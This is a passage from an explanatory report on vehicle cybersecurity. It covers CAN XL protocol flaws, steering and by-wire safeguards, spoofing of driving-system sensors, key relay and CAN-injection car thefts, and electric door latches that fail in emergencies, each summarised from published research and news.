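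An intruder can also attack without sending believable messages, by preventing the other ECUs from communicating. Of the 107 papers on defences in Serag and colleagues' survey, 88 mainly protect messages from forgery and alteration, and only five mainly keep communication going. Serag and colleagues found no effective defence against easily repeated attacks on communication by intruders who can bypass an ECU's normal network controller and put raw signals on the wires. Researchers have shown that software alone can sometimes bypass the controller in this way, without any physical access. In a car with hydraulic brakes, losing the network disables automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, but the brake pedal still works. The loss is much more serious if the pedal itself depends on the network.

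### Will newer networks fix it?

CAN XL, the latest version of CAN, solves the space problem because each message has ample room for a full authentication code. One message can hold 2,048 bytes, as Lennartsson (2026) notes in *11 reasons to use CAN XL*. CAN XL also runs at up to 20 megabits per second, according to the trade association CAN in Automation.

Zhaozhou Tang and five colleagues examined CAN XL's rules for sharing the wires in *A Formal Security Analysis of CAN XL*, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. Formal analysis generally means modelling a system's rules mathematically and having software search for permitted sequences of events that break a security requirement. According to Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026), the team found seven previously unknown flaws, confirmed them in commercial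 CAN XL hardware and demonstrated attacks on a test bench that imitates a car's network. An intruder could alter or intercept messages, force individual ECUs off the network, or give different ECUs different information. Several of the attacks were faster and harder to detect than their equivalents on classic CAN.

All of the attacks require the attacker to already control a computer on the car's internal network. The study does not show a way into a car, and few production cars use CAN XL yet. It is valuable mostly because it came early, since changing a standard is far cheaper before millions of vehicles contain chips that follow it. The researchers proposed rule changes that would prevent several of the attacks, and also recommended message authentication and intrusion detection. One manufacturer has released a fix for its device, but it apparently addresses a bug in that product and not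 the seven flaws in the standard, which require a change to the standard itself.

Georgia Tech also reports that the core rules of CAN XL keep every known weakness of the older versions. The survey by Serag and colleagues was slightly more favourable, finding that CAN XL probably avoids one of the 14 attacks they compared if its optional error handling is switched off. However, switching it off also removes a useful defence, the ability to push a misbehaving ECU off the network. The two studies share five researchers, so their agreement on the broader point is not independent confirmation.

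Suppliers are more optimistic. In slides from January 2026, Lennartsson of Kvaser, which makes CAN equipment, lists "inherent detection of alien attacks" among the advantages of CAN XL, because messages that break the protocol's rules are easy to spot. That may be true, but it helps little against an intruder who can exploit a flaw in the rules by sending messages that follow them.

An add-on called CANsec will encrypt and authenticate CAN XL messages. Serag and colleagues used formal methods to check the draft, together with MACsec, its counterpart for automotive Ethernet. Both protect against an outsider who lacks the key, but not against a compromised ECU that has it. CANsec is still under development, so the finding about it could change.

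### How much can a steering limit do?

If a false command reaches the steering ECU with a valid code, the last electronic defence is to check the command itself. The ECU can refuse a value that is too large, changes too fast or makes no sense at the current speed.

Limiting the size of commands works better for steering than for braking. Lane keeping normally needs only gentle movements, so a low limit has little effect on it. Emergency braking sometimes needs all the grip the tyres have, and a brake ECU without information about the road ahead cannot determine whether a request for full braking is a real emergency. It can check how long the request lasts and compare wheel speeds, but it cannot block full braking altogether.

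For lane keeping in cars, R79 limits sideways acceleration to about 3 m/s². In 2020 an electric vehicle association proposed raising the limit to 4 m/s² at speeds up to 60 km/h, falling back to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020). GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the Netherlands objected to a revised proposal in February 2021 because drivers might rely on the system too much, and that the UN working group put it on hold.

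How much time does the limit buy? Take a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide. It has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. If the steering suddenly produces the full permitted acceleration on a straight road, the time to reach the line is:

t = √(2 × distance ÷ acceleration) = √(2 × 0.85 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.75 seconds

At 100 km/h the car covers about 21 metres in that time, and it crosses the line with a sideways speed of about 2.3 metres per second. In practice the acceleration takes a moment to build up, and if it rises evenly over 0.6 seconds, the car reaches the line after about one second.

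That is still too short for a driver who may need a second or two to notice that something is wrong. A lower limit would give the driver more time, but it would also restrict lane keeping on bends. Giving the driver two seconds would require a limit of about 0.43 m/s². At 100 km/h, lane keeping could then follow only bends with a radius of more than about 1.8 kilometres, compared with about 260 metres under the present limit, and no carmaker would sell such a system. The limit makes a false command less violent and gives the driver or a detector a little more time, but the system still needs a way to detect that the command is false.

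The limit must also be somewhere the attacker cannot change it. R79 governs how an approved lane-keeping function behaves, but if that limit is a number in the camera's ECU, an intruder who controls the ECU can ignore it. A limit in the steering ECU holds until the intruder gets into that ECU too. The safest place is a separate monitoring chip with its own small program, or the motor's electronics. But a purely physical limit cannot be very low, because the motor needs little force on the motorway but must also turn the wheels of a stationary car when parking.

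### Overriding the car by hand

The driver can resist a wrong steering command. For corrective and emergency steering, United Nations rules limit the force this takes at the wheel to 50 newtons, about the weight of a five-kilogram bag. Most adults who are holding the wheel can apply that much force.

In a car with a steering column, part of this protection is mechanical. The driver and the motor act on the same piece of steel, so the driver can overpower the motor if its torque is low enough. The steering ECU should also detect the driver's effort and give way, but an intruder who controls the ECU could disable this software function and use the motor's full strength. The 50-newton limit applies to a working system, so a driver whose steering ECU has been taken over may need considerably more force.

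### When the mechanical backup goes

By-wire systems remove the physical link between the driver and the steering or brakes, so the driver's override becomes just another input to a computer. An attacker who controls that computer can ignore the driver completely, and one who blocks its communication may leave the driver with no control at all. The steering column or hydraulic pipes in an ordinary car would prevent that loss of control.

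R79 used to require a mechanical link, which its drafters considered practically incapable of failing if it was strong enough. That was a good assumption for security too, as software cannot break a steel column. The United Nations text now permits steering without one and adds rules about failures:

- If the electronic link between the steering wheel and the road wheels fails, the driver must still be able to steer as well as in an intact car.
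- If that link loses its source of energy, the stored energy must last for at least 24 figures of eight at 10 km/h, with loops 40 metres across. That works out at about 6 kilometres, or 36 minutes of driving.
- With a fault serious enough to trigger the main warning, it must not be possible to keep driving indefinitely above 10 km/h.
- If brakes and steering share an energy source and it fails, steering has priority, and the next application of the brakes must still reach a set performance.

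UN R13-H, the corresponding regulation for car brakes, accepts a larger loss. In its standard test from 100 km/h, a car must stop within 70 metres with intact brakes and within 168 metres after part of the system fails. Traditional cars achieve this with two separate hydraulic circuits, so a leak in one leaves the other working. A by-wire design has to do the same with two electrical channels and two power supplies.

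These measures are sensible protection against breakdowns, but R79 assumes, unless it states otherwise, that no more than one steering failure occurs at a time. That is reasonable for worn connectors and dead batteries, because two independent faults in the same minute are very unlikely. But an attacker can deliberately cause two failures at once, so a car whose two channels share a software flaw could pass every redundancy test and still lose both channels to a single attack.

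To protect against attackers as well, the backup has to differ from the main channel. It could use another chip, software from another team and separate keys, with no connection to the networks that lead to the modem. Dedicated wires from the pedal to the brakes would also keep the driver's command off the shared network, where an intruder could block it. Serag and colleagues expect carmakers to reserve such wiring for essential functions, because wiring is already among the most expensive and heaviest parts of a car. Braking and steering would seem to qualify. With two different channels, the manufacturer would have to develop and maintain two sets of software. It would also need a rule for which channel to follow when they disagree, and attackers may try to exploit that rule.

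Some automated vehicles will have no manual controls to fall back on. In November 2025 the international associations of carmakers and parts suppliers proposed changes to R79 that would allow approval of such vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Nobody can take over the steering in these vehicles, so the second channel has to stop them even if an intruder controls the first.

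## Can an automated driving system be misled without breaking into the car?

Yes, researchers have made driving software miss real obstacles, brake for objects that did not exist and steer along false lane lines without accessing the car's computers. Gateways and message authentication don't prevent this, because every message inside the car is genuine. It is much less certain how often such deception would work in ordinary traffic. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and research software, and when one team tried published attacks on commercially available cars, nearly all of the attacks failed.

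### From sensors to brakes

An ADS uses several kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and texture, so only they can read a sign. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Radar works similarly with radio waves. It measures speed well and works in fog, but its picture is coarser. A satellite receiver estimates the car's position, and motion sensors track how the car moves between satellite readings.

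Software then turns these signals into movement in stages. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception, describes them. The software first cleans and aligns the data. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples, then detect and classify objects. Other software tracks each object and predicts where it will go. Meanwhile, the car works out its own position, often by comparing lidar points with a detailed map. A planner chooses a path and speed for the next few seconds, and a controller converts them into commands for the throttle, steering and brakes.

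False input can enter at any sensor, but it must get through every later stage to do harm. This is the main argument of *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on cars, drones and ground robots. For example, a phantom car must appear in enough successive frames for the tracker to accept it. It must also be close to the real car's path, or seem to be moving into it, and outweigh the data from the other sensors. Many papers show only that one component made a mistake.

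Gupta and Passerone consider sensor input the most exposed part of the system. An attacker usually needs privileged access to the developer's systems to corrupt a model's training data, but can interfere with sensor input just by placing a printed sign or a light source in the camera's view.

### Ways to deceive a sensor

The classes of deception differ in what the attacker needs and in what tends to go wrong:

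| What the attacker falsifies | Possible effect | Precondition | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance of signs, road surfaces or objects | The car misses a stop sign, misreads a speed limit or drifts out of its lane | A place in the camera's view | Distance, movement and lighting change the image |
| Lidar returns | The car brakes for a phantom or fails to brake for a real obstacle | A line of sight to the sensor, and suitable equipment | Narrow angles, few false points, defences in newer lidars |
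| Radar returns | The car misjudges an object's distance, direction or existence | A transmitter or reflector within range | The signal weakens with distance |
| Satellite signals | The car misjudges its own position | False signals that match the real ones closely | Errors of a metre or more, other position sensors |
| The camera's operation, through sound, electrical interference or strong light | The image blurs, breaks up or washes out | Usually closeness and precise aim | Background noise, shielding, the way the sensor is mounted |

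Some of these attacks need no electronics. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which unusually shaped objects confused lidar software, and one in which the camera and lidar both missed the same object. Gupta and Passerone cite a test in which reflected sunlight alone made a classifier read a 30 km/h speed limit sign as 80 km/h.

False satellite signals can mislead even a car that also has lidar and motion sensors. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which such signals shifted the combined position estimate far enough to take a vehicle off the road, though only at moments when the satellite reading outweighed the other sensors. The car in the earlier lane-keeping example had only 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so an error of one metre would be enough to take it out of its lane if it relied on the false position.

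### How realistic are the tests?

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulates how emergency braking and cruise control respond when the lidar's list of objects is wrong. Both controllers were deliberately simple. The emergency braking controller braked hard when the estimated time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and the cruise controller kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds to the car ahead. In motorway driving with correct data, there were no collisions.

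The researchers then removed the car ahead from the list for more than 0.4 seconds, and the simulated car crashed in 27.3% of motorway runs. When the car ahead reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment. This delayed braking by an average of 0.6 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 17 metres. A phantom obstacle caused emergency braking in 41.8% of motorway runs. In nearly three quarters of those cases, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds.

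These percentages describe how two controllers react to wrong data. They don't measure how easily someone could make the data wrong, because Ganiuly and colleagues edited the list of objects directly. It is also unclear why the controller braked hard in 6.1% of normal runs when the lowest time to collision in those runs was 1.6 seconds, well above the threshold, so the exact figures are less trustworthy than the pattern.

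In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) simulated two research models, Transfuser and Interfuser, that drive directly from sensor data, and disturbed only their cameras. The score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by penalties for mistakes, so that hitting a pedestrian halves it. Continuous blur, which imitates the effect of sound on a camera's stabiliser, lowered Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13 and Interfuser's from 74 to 1.5. Even occasional blur lowered Transfuser's score to 18 when they blurred every fourth frame and to 36 when they blurred every eleventh, or about two frames a second.

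These results all come from one simulated route of 1,130 metres, and chance clearly played a part, because Interfuser scored higher under some kinds of interference than under none. One of the three attacks altered the digital image, which on a real car would require breaking into the car.

Physical tests on small vehicles resolve some doubts about simulation but raise others. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, projected false lane lines in front of small robot cars and caused large steering errors. The cars moved at 1 to 2 metres per second and had one camera, so there was no second sensor to check its readings against. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world deception of a robot's lidar-based self-positioning over a long route.

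Early lidar attacks did not transfer easily to full driving software. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers first replayed known attacks against Apollo, the driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and failed to create a single false obstacle. A real car reflects many more points over a wider angle than their equipment could imitate.

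The equipment has since improved. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) made objects disappear from the lidar data of a real vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. They did this from up to 110 metres away, with a success rate of at least 96%, and kept it up until the vehicle was within its braking distance of 20 metres. They report that the method can work even on recent lidars that mark their pulses to recognise false ones. The high-speed test covered only the sensor. They also attacked a vehicle running a whole driving system, the open-source Autoware, but only at 5 km/h, at night, on a private road.

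The best evidence for cars on sale concerns traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first success against a commercial sign-recognition system. Wang, Xie and colleagues checked how widely such results hold in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024). They borrowed or rented four recent models from leading US brands and drove them across the roof of a car park at 5 mph (8 km/h), past altered stop and speed limit signs. They used three published methods for hiding a sign from the software, chosen because each had already worked on software it was not designed for.

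Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two worked every time, both against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems generous, because the estimate counts all sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and assumes that all models of a brand behave alike. They also judged success by the sign shown on the driver's display, so the test did not involve a car that brakes for stop signs by itself.

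### Why did the commercial cars resist?

The car's memory of signs appears to be part of the answer. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within about three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. To make the car accept a false sign, it has to work only once. Suppose the car has *n* independent chances to recognise a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability *p*:

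chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five frames, hiding an object works about 3% of the time and planting a false one about 97%, because hiding must succeed in every frame and planting in only one. Real frames are not independent, so the exact figures will differ, but planting is still more likely to succeed.

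The team then recalculated the earlier attacks' success rates with memory taken into account, using printed signs measured outdoors. The success rate for hiding a sign fell from 47–87% to 5–45%, even for an attacker with complete knowledge of the recognition software. For one of the methods, the calculated success rate of false signs was 88% with full knowledge of the software and 64% without it.

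The tests on the four cars covered only hiding real signs, which is harder than showing false ones when a car has memory. The results are therefore little evidence that the cars would resist false signs.

Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car on which two attacks succeeded had it. The attackers' ignorance of the software probably matters too, since they had to design each altered sign on a publicly available model and hope that the car's private model would make the same mistake. Wang, Xie and colleagues could not separate these causes because they could not inspect the commercial systems. With three runs per combination, they may also have missed attacks that work occasionally.

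### Do the sensors have to agree?

A picture of a pedestrian may fool a camera, but lidar measures a flat surface. Comparing sensors is therefore an obvious defence, and Zhang and colleagues find that combining them makes systems harder to fool through a single sensor. How much harder depends on the hardware and on where the system compares the sensors' data.

Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Gupta and Passerone, while Tesla's system has eight to eleven outside cameras and no lidar. A Tesla can compare images from overlapping cameras or successive images from one camera, but it has no laser measurement to check a suspicious image against.

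With late fusion, software interprets each sensor's data separately before the system compares the results, so disagreements are visible. Early fusion combines the raw data first, and some systems merge partly processed data. These last two designs can extract more from faint signals, but Gupta and Passerone warn that a disturbance in one sensor can then spread into the combined data before it has been checked. Sahu and colleagues' results fit that warning, since Transfuser failed when its cameras were blurred, even though its lidar data was intact.

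Designers still have to decide what the car does when its sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker needs to fool only one to stop it. If it brakes only when two agree, a phantom obstacle has less effect, but an attacker who blinds one sensor can hide a real obstacle. Giving more weight to whichever sensor is most reliable in the current weather is a sensible compromise for fog or rain, but it helps less against an attacker, who can target the sensor with the most weight.

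Requiring consistency over time has a similar drawback. Ganiuly and colleagues made their controller wait until an obstacle had appeared in three successive frames, and needless emergency braking for phantoms fell by 63.7%. At ten frames a second, waiting for the second and third frames would take 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres. That delay is tolerable for filtering out a flicker, but a phantom that lasts half a second would still get past the three-frame check.

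Better sensors can stop some false input earlier. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or mark them, so they can reject pulses they did not send. Satellite receivers can compare signals with each other and with the car's motion. Each of these measures protects only one kind of sensor, and Sato and colleagues' results suggest that attackers can adapt to them.

### Detectors and training

Another defence is a separate program that looks for signs of an attack. AD², a detector that Sahu and colleagues built, compares images from three overlapping cameras with each other and each image with the one before it. The detector is small, takes 0.16 milliseconds per check on a workstation graphics card, and does not need access to the driving model's internal calculations.

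In Sahu and colleagues' test, the detector classified all 4,450 samples correctly, but those samples came from the same simulator as the training data and contained the same three kinds of attack. They also acknowledge assuming that the attacker does not know about the detector. They argue that evading it would require very precise sound or electrical interference. This is plausible, but nobody has tested the detector against an attacker who tries to evade it.

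The test included only 1,780 undisturbed samples, so the absence of false alarms is limited evidence. Zero errors in that many samples is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 600, which at 20 checks a second would mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. A detector that can stop the car needs far longer tests, in real rain and low sun as well as in simulation.

Developers can also train the driving software on hostile inputs, so that it learns to drive safely despite them. In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a driving program against an opponent that plans several steps ahead to cause a collision. In simulated intersections, their program completed 87% of drives under the strongest attack, compared with 68% for the best earlier method. Programs without such training, including two designed for safe driving in normal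 conditions, completed less than 10%.

About 13% of drives still ended in a collision, and without any attack the program drove roughly 4% slower than the fastest alternative. It completed only 74.5% of drives under an attack of medium strength, fewer than under the strongest. Training against one opponent evidently does not protect equally well against weaker versions of it. The opponent directly changed the numbers that describe nearby vehicles, so the experiment does not show which of those changes anyone could produce through a real sensor.

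Gupta and Passerone add that training on hostile images generally makes a model less accurate on ordinary ones. A manufacturer might therefore accept more everyday mistakes to resist attacks that may never come. They would like common tests to inform such choices, because researchers use different data, models and measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare.

### The cost of braking at every doubt

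If a car stops as a precaution when it suspects that its sensors are wrong, an attacker who only wants to stop cars can easily do so. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) notes that hard braking for a phantom obstacle can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision, and that a phantom at a junction can hold a car at a green light and block traffic.

An attacker may not need to deceive a sensor. Zhang and colleagues describe research in which placing ordinary objects at chosen spots made planning software brake or detour unnecessarily. The sensors detected the objects correctly, but the planning software responded to them too cautiously. In another experiment, objects around a parked car led the software to predict that the car was about to move, so the approaching vehicle braked hard.

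An independent safety controller can limit what the main driving software does, for example by refusing to accelerate towards an obstacle. Interfuser has such a controller, and Sahu and colleagues credit it for the model's generally smaller losses under attack. The controller also made the model stop needlessly when there was no attack, so it ran out of time after 74% of the route. A safety controller is less independent if it gets its list of obstacles from the main driving software, because an attack that corrupts the list will make the controller brake for obstacles that don't exist or miss cars that do.

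A graduated response seems better than simply carrying on or stopping. In Ganiuly and colleagues' simulation, a rule that reduced speed when the lidar data became unstable cut collisions with the vanishing car from 27.3% to 9.4% of motorway runs, but increased journey times by 6.8%. Combining this rule with the three-frame wait and a limit on sudden changes in braking reduced collisions across all situations by 68.9% and needless emergency braking by 54.1%.

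If the doubt persists, the car may still have to reach a mitigated risk condition and find a stopping place using sensors that are no longer trusted. Sahu and colleagues suggest handing over to a backup controller with prepared manoeuvres, such as parking safely, but have not built one. A car with a record of its recent position and one trustworthy sensor left could probably slow down in its lane and perhaps reach the shoulder. An attacker could still delay the car, so the realistic aim is to ensure that deceiving a sensor causes nothing worse than a gentle delay.

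### One model from camera to brakes

In an end-to-end system, such as Transfuser or Interfuser, one trained model handles everything from perception to decision. The technical case for this design is strong. Developers can train all its parts together for good driving, whereas separate modules each have their own objective and pass their errors to the next. Separate modules also discard information. Once the detector has reported a pedestrian, the planner may have no record that the figure was flat or flickered. An end-to-end model could use such clues if its training rewarded doing so.

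However, errors are harder to trace in an end-to-end model. Suppose a car brakes for a poster of a pedestrian. In a modular system, the log might show that the camera software reported a person 20 metres ahead, that the lidar found none, and that the planner braked correctly given the camera software's output. An investigator would then know to examine the camera software. In an end-to-end model, the stages pass long lists of numbers with no fixed meaning to each other, so the log may show only the input images and the braking command.

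Investigators can rerun the recorded data with part of the image covered and check whether the braking disappears. To make this possible, the manufacturer would have to keep the raw recording and the exact version of the software. Some models can also produce a list of objects alongside their driving commands, but the list does not necessarily explain the command. Even a perfect explanation would identify only what the model reacted to. Investigators would need witnesses and footage from other cameras to determine whether someone put the poster there to stop cars.

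The same opacity weakens some defences. Sahu and colleagues note that many attack detectors check intermediate results, such as the outlines of detected objects, which an end-to-end model may not provide. AD² therefore examines the camera images instead. It can flag a blurred image, but it cannot show whether the blur changed the car's decision.

It remains unclear whether modular or end-to-end systems are easier to deceive. Zhang and colleagues left end-to-end driving out of their review, and Sahu and colleagues did not test a modular system against the same attacks. For now, the stronger argument against end-to-end models is that they are harder to verify. A manufacturer can test each module against false input and show where an error stops, but must test an end-to-end model mostly as a whole, over far more situations. Japan has made a regulatory proposal on end-to-end systems. A separate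 braking system with its own sensor would restore one point at which engineers can check the model's decisions, but they would again have to decide how readily it should brake.

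## How are car locks defeated, and why must doors still open in an emergency?

Thieves have deceived car locks far more often than anyone has deceived a driving system. Most electronic thefts leave the latch undamaged and exploit how the car recognises its key. Locks must also let occupants out, even when a crash has cut the power. Some people have died in burning cars because the electric doors would not open.

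### How a car recognises its key

A remote key and its car share a secret number. Each time the driver presses the button, the key combines the secret with a counter to compute a new code, called a rolling code. The car does the same calculation and accepts only codes further along the sequence than the last one it accepted, so a recording of an old code won't open it. The scheme fails if someone works out the secret. If the maker gave thousands of devices the same secret, working it out once defeats the scheme on all of them.

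Passive entry lets the driver unlock the car without pressing a button on the key. When the driver touches the door handle, the car sends a weak radio signal containing a random number. The key, still in the driver's pocket, computes an answer from that number and its stored secret and sends it back. A correct answer proves that it came from the right key, but not that the key is nearby. The car's software treats any key that answers correctly as nearby, because the weak signal normally carries only a metre or two.

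An immobiliser is a separate check. The ECU that controls the engine or motor will not let it start until a chip in the key has answered a similar challenge. The car's radio signal powers the chip, so it works even if the key's battery is flat. A thief who breaks a window can get in but cannot simply drive the car away.

Phone keys store the secret in a protected part of the phone and communicate over Bluetooth or another short-range radio link. The owner can lend a key to a relative, or cancel it, without visiting a dealer. But these functions usually depend on an online account, so whoever controls the account may control the doors.

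### Measuring how far away the key is

In one common type of theft, thieves relay signals between the car and a key that is out of range, perhaps inside the owner's house. The car opens because its software treats a received signal as proof that the key is nearby, even though the cryptography works as designed. *CAN Injection* (2023) quotes two remedies from Ken Tindell, chief technology officer of the vehicle network company Canis Automotive Labs. Owners can keep keys in a metal box, and some carmakers supply keys with a sleep mode that starts after a few minutes without movement. Sleep mode protects a car outside the house at night, but not one in a supermarket car park while the owner walks around with the key.

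Ultra-wideband radio (UWB) deals with the cause by measuring distance directly. The car sends a very short pulse, the key replies after a known delay, and the car times the exchange:

distance = speed of light × (total time − key's reply delay) ÷ 2

A radio signal takes about 13 billionths of a second to reach a key two metres away and return, and about 200 billionths for a key 30 metres away. Equipment that relays the signal can only add to this time, since nothing travels faster than light. A timing error of one billionth of a second changes the measured distance by only 15 centimetres, so a good receiver can distinguish a key at the car door from one inside the house. The pulses also need an unpredictable pattern, or an attacker could send a false reply early and make the key seem closer than it is.

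UWB hardware does not stop relay attacks unless the car uses it to check how far away the key is. In 2024 the Chinese security company GoGoByte opened and started a UWB-equipped Tesla Model 3 by extending its key signal. Tesla was not yet using the distance measurement to decide whether to unlock. A PIN that the driver must enter before setting off would have stopped a thief from driving away, but not from taking what was inside.

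### The theft of Ian Tabor's car

Better keys do not help if a thief can bypass the key system. On 24 April 2022 the security researcher Ian Tabor found that someone had damaged the front bumper and left headlight of his Toyota RAV4, parked on a London street, according to Dark Reading's *Cybercriminals ‘CAN’ steal your car, using novel IoT hack*. Thieves took the car that July. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2023-29389* (2023), gives July 2022 as an example of when thieves had used the flaw it describes. McManus instead dates the theft to 2023, the year Tindell, a friend of Tabor's, published an explanation of it.

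MITRE attributes the vulnerability to ECUs automatically trusting each other's messages. The headlight wiring was part of the internal network that carried confirmation of a valid key. Thieves who reached that wiring could send false messages that made the car unlock and start as if its key were present. UWB would not have prevented this, because the false message replaces the result of the key check. The weakness extends beyond Toyota. Tindell writes in *The CAN injection attack* that sellers of these theft devices list many models from many manufacturers.

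Halfacree reports in *Gone in a Minute or So* that Tindell proposed a software update as the quicker fix and authenticated messages as the lasting one. The authentication would work much as it does for brakes. Carmakers can also put wiring near the outside of the car on a separate network, behind a gateway that never accepts a key confirmation from that network.

The manufacturer's British arm, Toyota GB, says it introduced stronger security hardware on the most targeted Lexus models in October 2021 and on Toyota models in October 2022. For some older cars, it offered a metal plate, at the owner's expense, that blocks access to the wiring, and promised a further upgrade without saying how it would work. It did not issue a recall, saying that British recalls require a fault that could injure someone and that theft does not qualify.

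In *Toyota and Lexus owners could be owed compensation*, the law firm Leigh Day accuses Toyota of keeping the problem quiet to avoid an expensive recall. The firm was recruiting owners for a claim, so it had an interest in interpreting Toyota's conduct as harshly as possible. But Toyota GB says it chose not to share its theft data with customers because thieves could use it.

### Did the fixes work?

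Toyota GB reports a "significant" drop in thefts of the models with new hardware, but gives no figures. The timing is encouraging, though thieves may also have moved to older cars that were still easy to steal, in which case the hardware protected the cars fitted with it without reducing theft overall. The plate looks weaker. Two owners who commented under Toyota GB's statement said thieves had taken their RAV4s despite it, one of them in a few minutes. Two complaints aren't enough to estimate a failure rate, but they are consistent with the plate's design, which only delays access to a network that still accepts every message as genuine.

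American insurance data offer a clearer test of a different fix. Many Hyundai and Kia cars sold in the US had no electronic immobiliser, and thefts rose sharply after videos about this spread online. The manufacturers released a software update in 2023. The insurer-funded Highway Loss Data Institute found that theft claims were roughly half as frequent for updated cars as for similar cars without the update. Both groups were on the road at the same time, so this is much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. It supports immobilisers in general, but to judge UWB or authenticated wiring, insurers would need to know which individual cars have them and whether they are switched on.

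### One secret for two million cars

Extra security equipment can give thieves a new way into a car. At least 2.2 million cars have a dealer-fitted device that thieves could use to unlock the doors over Bluetooth from about five yards (4.5 metres) away, according to UC San Diego's *2 Million Cars with Anti-Theft Systems Installed by Dealers*. The device can also prevent a car from starting if it isn't already running. Every unit used the same secret key, so researchers who worked out one unit's key had the key to all of them.

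Dealers used the devices to manage their stock, then offered them to buyers as a paid upgrade. If the buyer declined, the device stayed active in the car. The supplier, Acrisure, released a fix on 20 July 2026, but owners have to install it through an app, and many do not know they have the device. The UC San Diego researchers recommend requiring a button press inside the car to pair a new phone, which would be a sensible rule for most phone keys.

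Owners can be locked out through their online accounts even when the car itself has no flaw. *When Grey-Market Loopholes Leave Cars Open to Ransom* (Ligun, 2025) describes owners in Russia who lost access to the "master accounts" of their Chinese cars. The doors would not open, the engines would not start, and some owners received ransom demands. The cars had reached Russia through unofficial imports, and weak registration had left the accounts under other people's control. Ligun works for Upstream, which sells vehicle security services, but attributes the lockouts to poor administration rather than skilled hacking. To prevent them, the manufacturer should check ownership before transferring an account, require a second proof of identity at login, and give the person with the car a way to remove old users.

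### When the alarm company was attacked

In January 2026 an attack on one company, the Russian alarm provider Delta, appears to have locked many owners out at once. Delta, whose alarms protect homes, businesses and vehicles, blamed an unnamed "hostile foreign state". The Record's *Russian security systems firm Delta hit by cyberattack, services disrupted* reports that Delta's marketing director, Valery Ushkov, admitted the company's architecture could not withstand the attack. Delta's website and phone lines were still down the next day.

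The attack's effect on cars is less certain. The Telegram news channel Baza reported that drivers could not unlock their cars or silence the alarms. The newspaper Kommersant also had accounts of doors locking unexpectedly and engines stopping while cars were moving. The Record could not verify the customers' reports. *Cyberattack cripples cars across Russia* (Cimpanu, 2026) describes much the same effects but takes them from local media, so it adds little independent support. McManus describes a narrower problem, in which owners could not unlock or start their cars with the phone app.

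If the app alone had failed, a driver with a working key should still have been able to get in. Doors that lock by themselves and engines that cut out suggest either that the attackers sent commands or that the alarm units reacted badly to losing contact with their server. It is unclear from public accounts which happened. Either way, an alarm should work with its own key when the server is gone, and it should be physically unable to stop a running engine. The American dealer-fitted device had other faults, but it was physically unable to stop a running engine.

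### Doors that need electricity

In an ordinary car door, the handle pulls a rod or cable that releases the latch. With an electric latch, the handle or a button signals a small motor to release it. This lets designers fit flush handles, which reduce air resistance slightly and look modern.

Electric cars usually have a large battery for driving and a small 12-volt one for the doors, lights and computers. In a severe crash the car disconnects the large battery to reduce the danger of shock and fire, so the small one stops charging. If the crash has also damaged the small battery or its wiring, the door buttons stop working. Electric door handles can fail without warning (Fortune, 2025). A flat 12-volt battery can also disable the buttons in a parked car.

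Cars with electric latches often have a manual release inside as a backup, and *So Your Electronic Door Handle's Failed* (Menon, 2026) advises trapped occupants to find and use it. In Tesla's front doors, the release is a lever beside the window switches. Passengers normally press a button to get out, so many have never used the lever and would have trouble finding it in a smoke-filled car.

Bloomberg's reporters found at least 15 deaths in a dozen incidents in which a Tesla crashed and caught fire and the occupants or rescuers could not open the doors. Some of these people had survived the impact, according to Claims Journal's *US to Begin Work on New Car Door Safety Rules* (2026). Some of the 15 might have died even if the doors had opened. The count may also miss cases, since it relies on what reporters could find in public records.

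### What regulators have done about Tesla's doors

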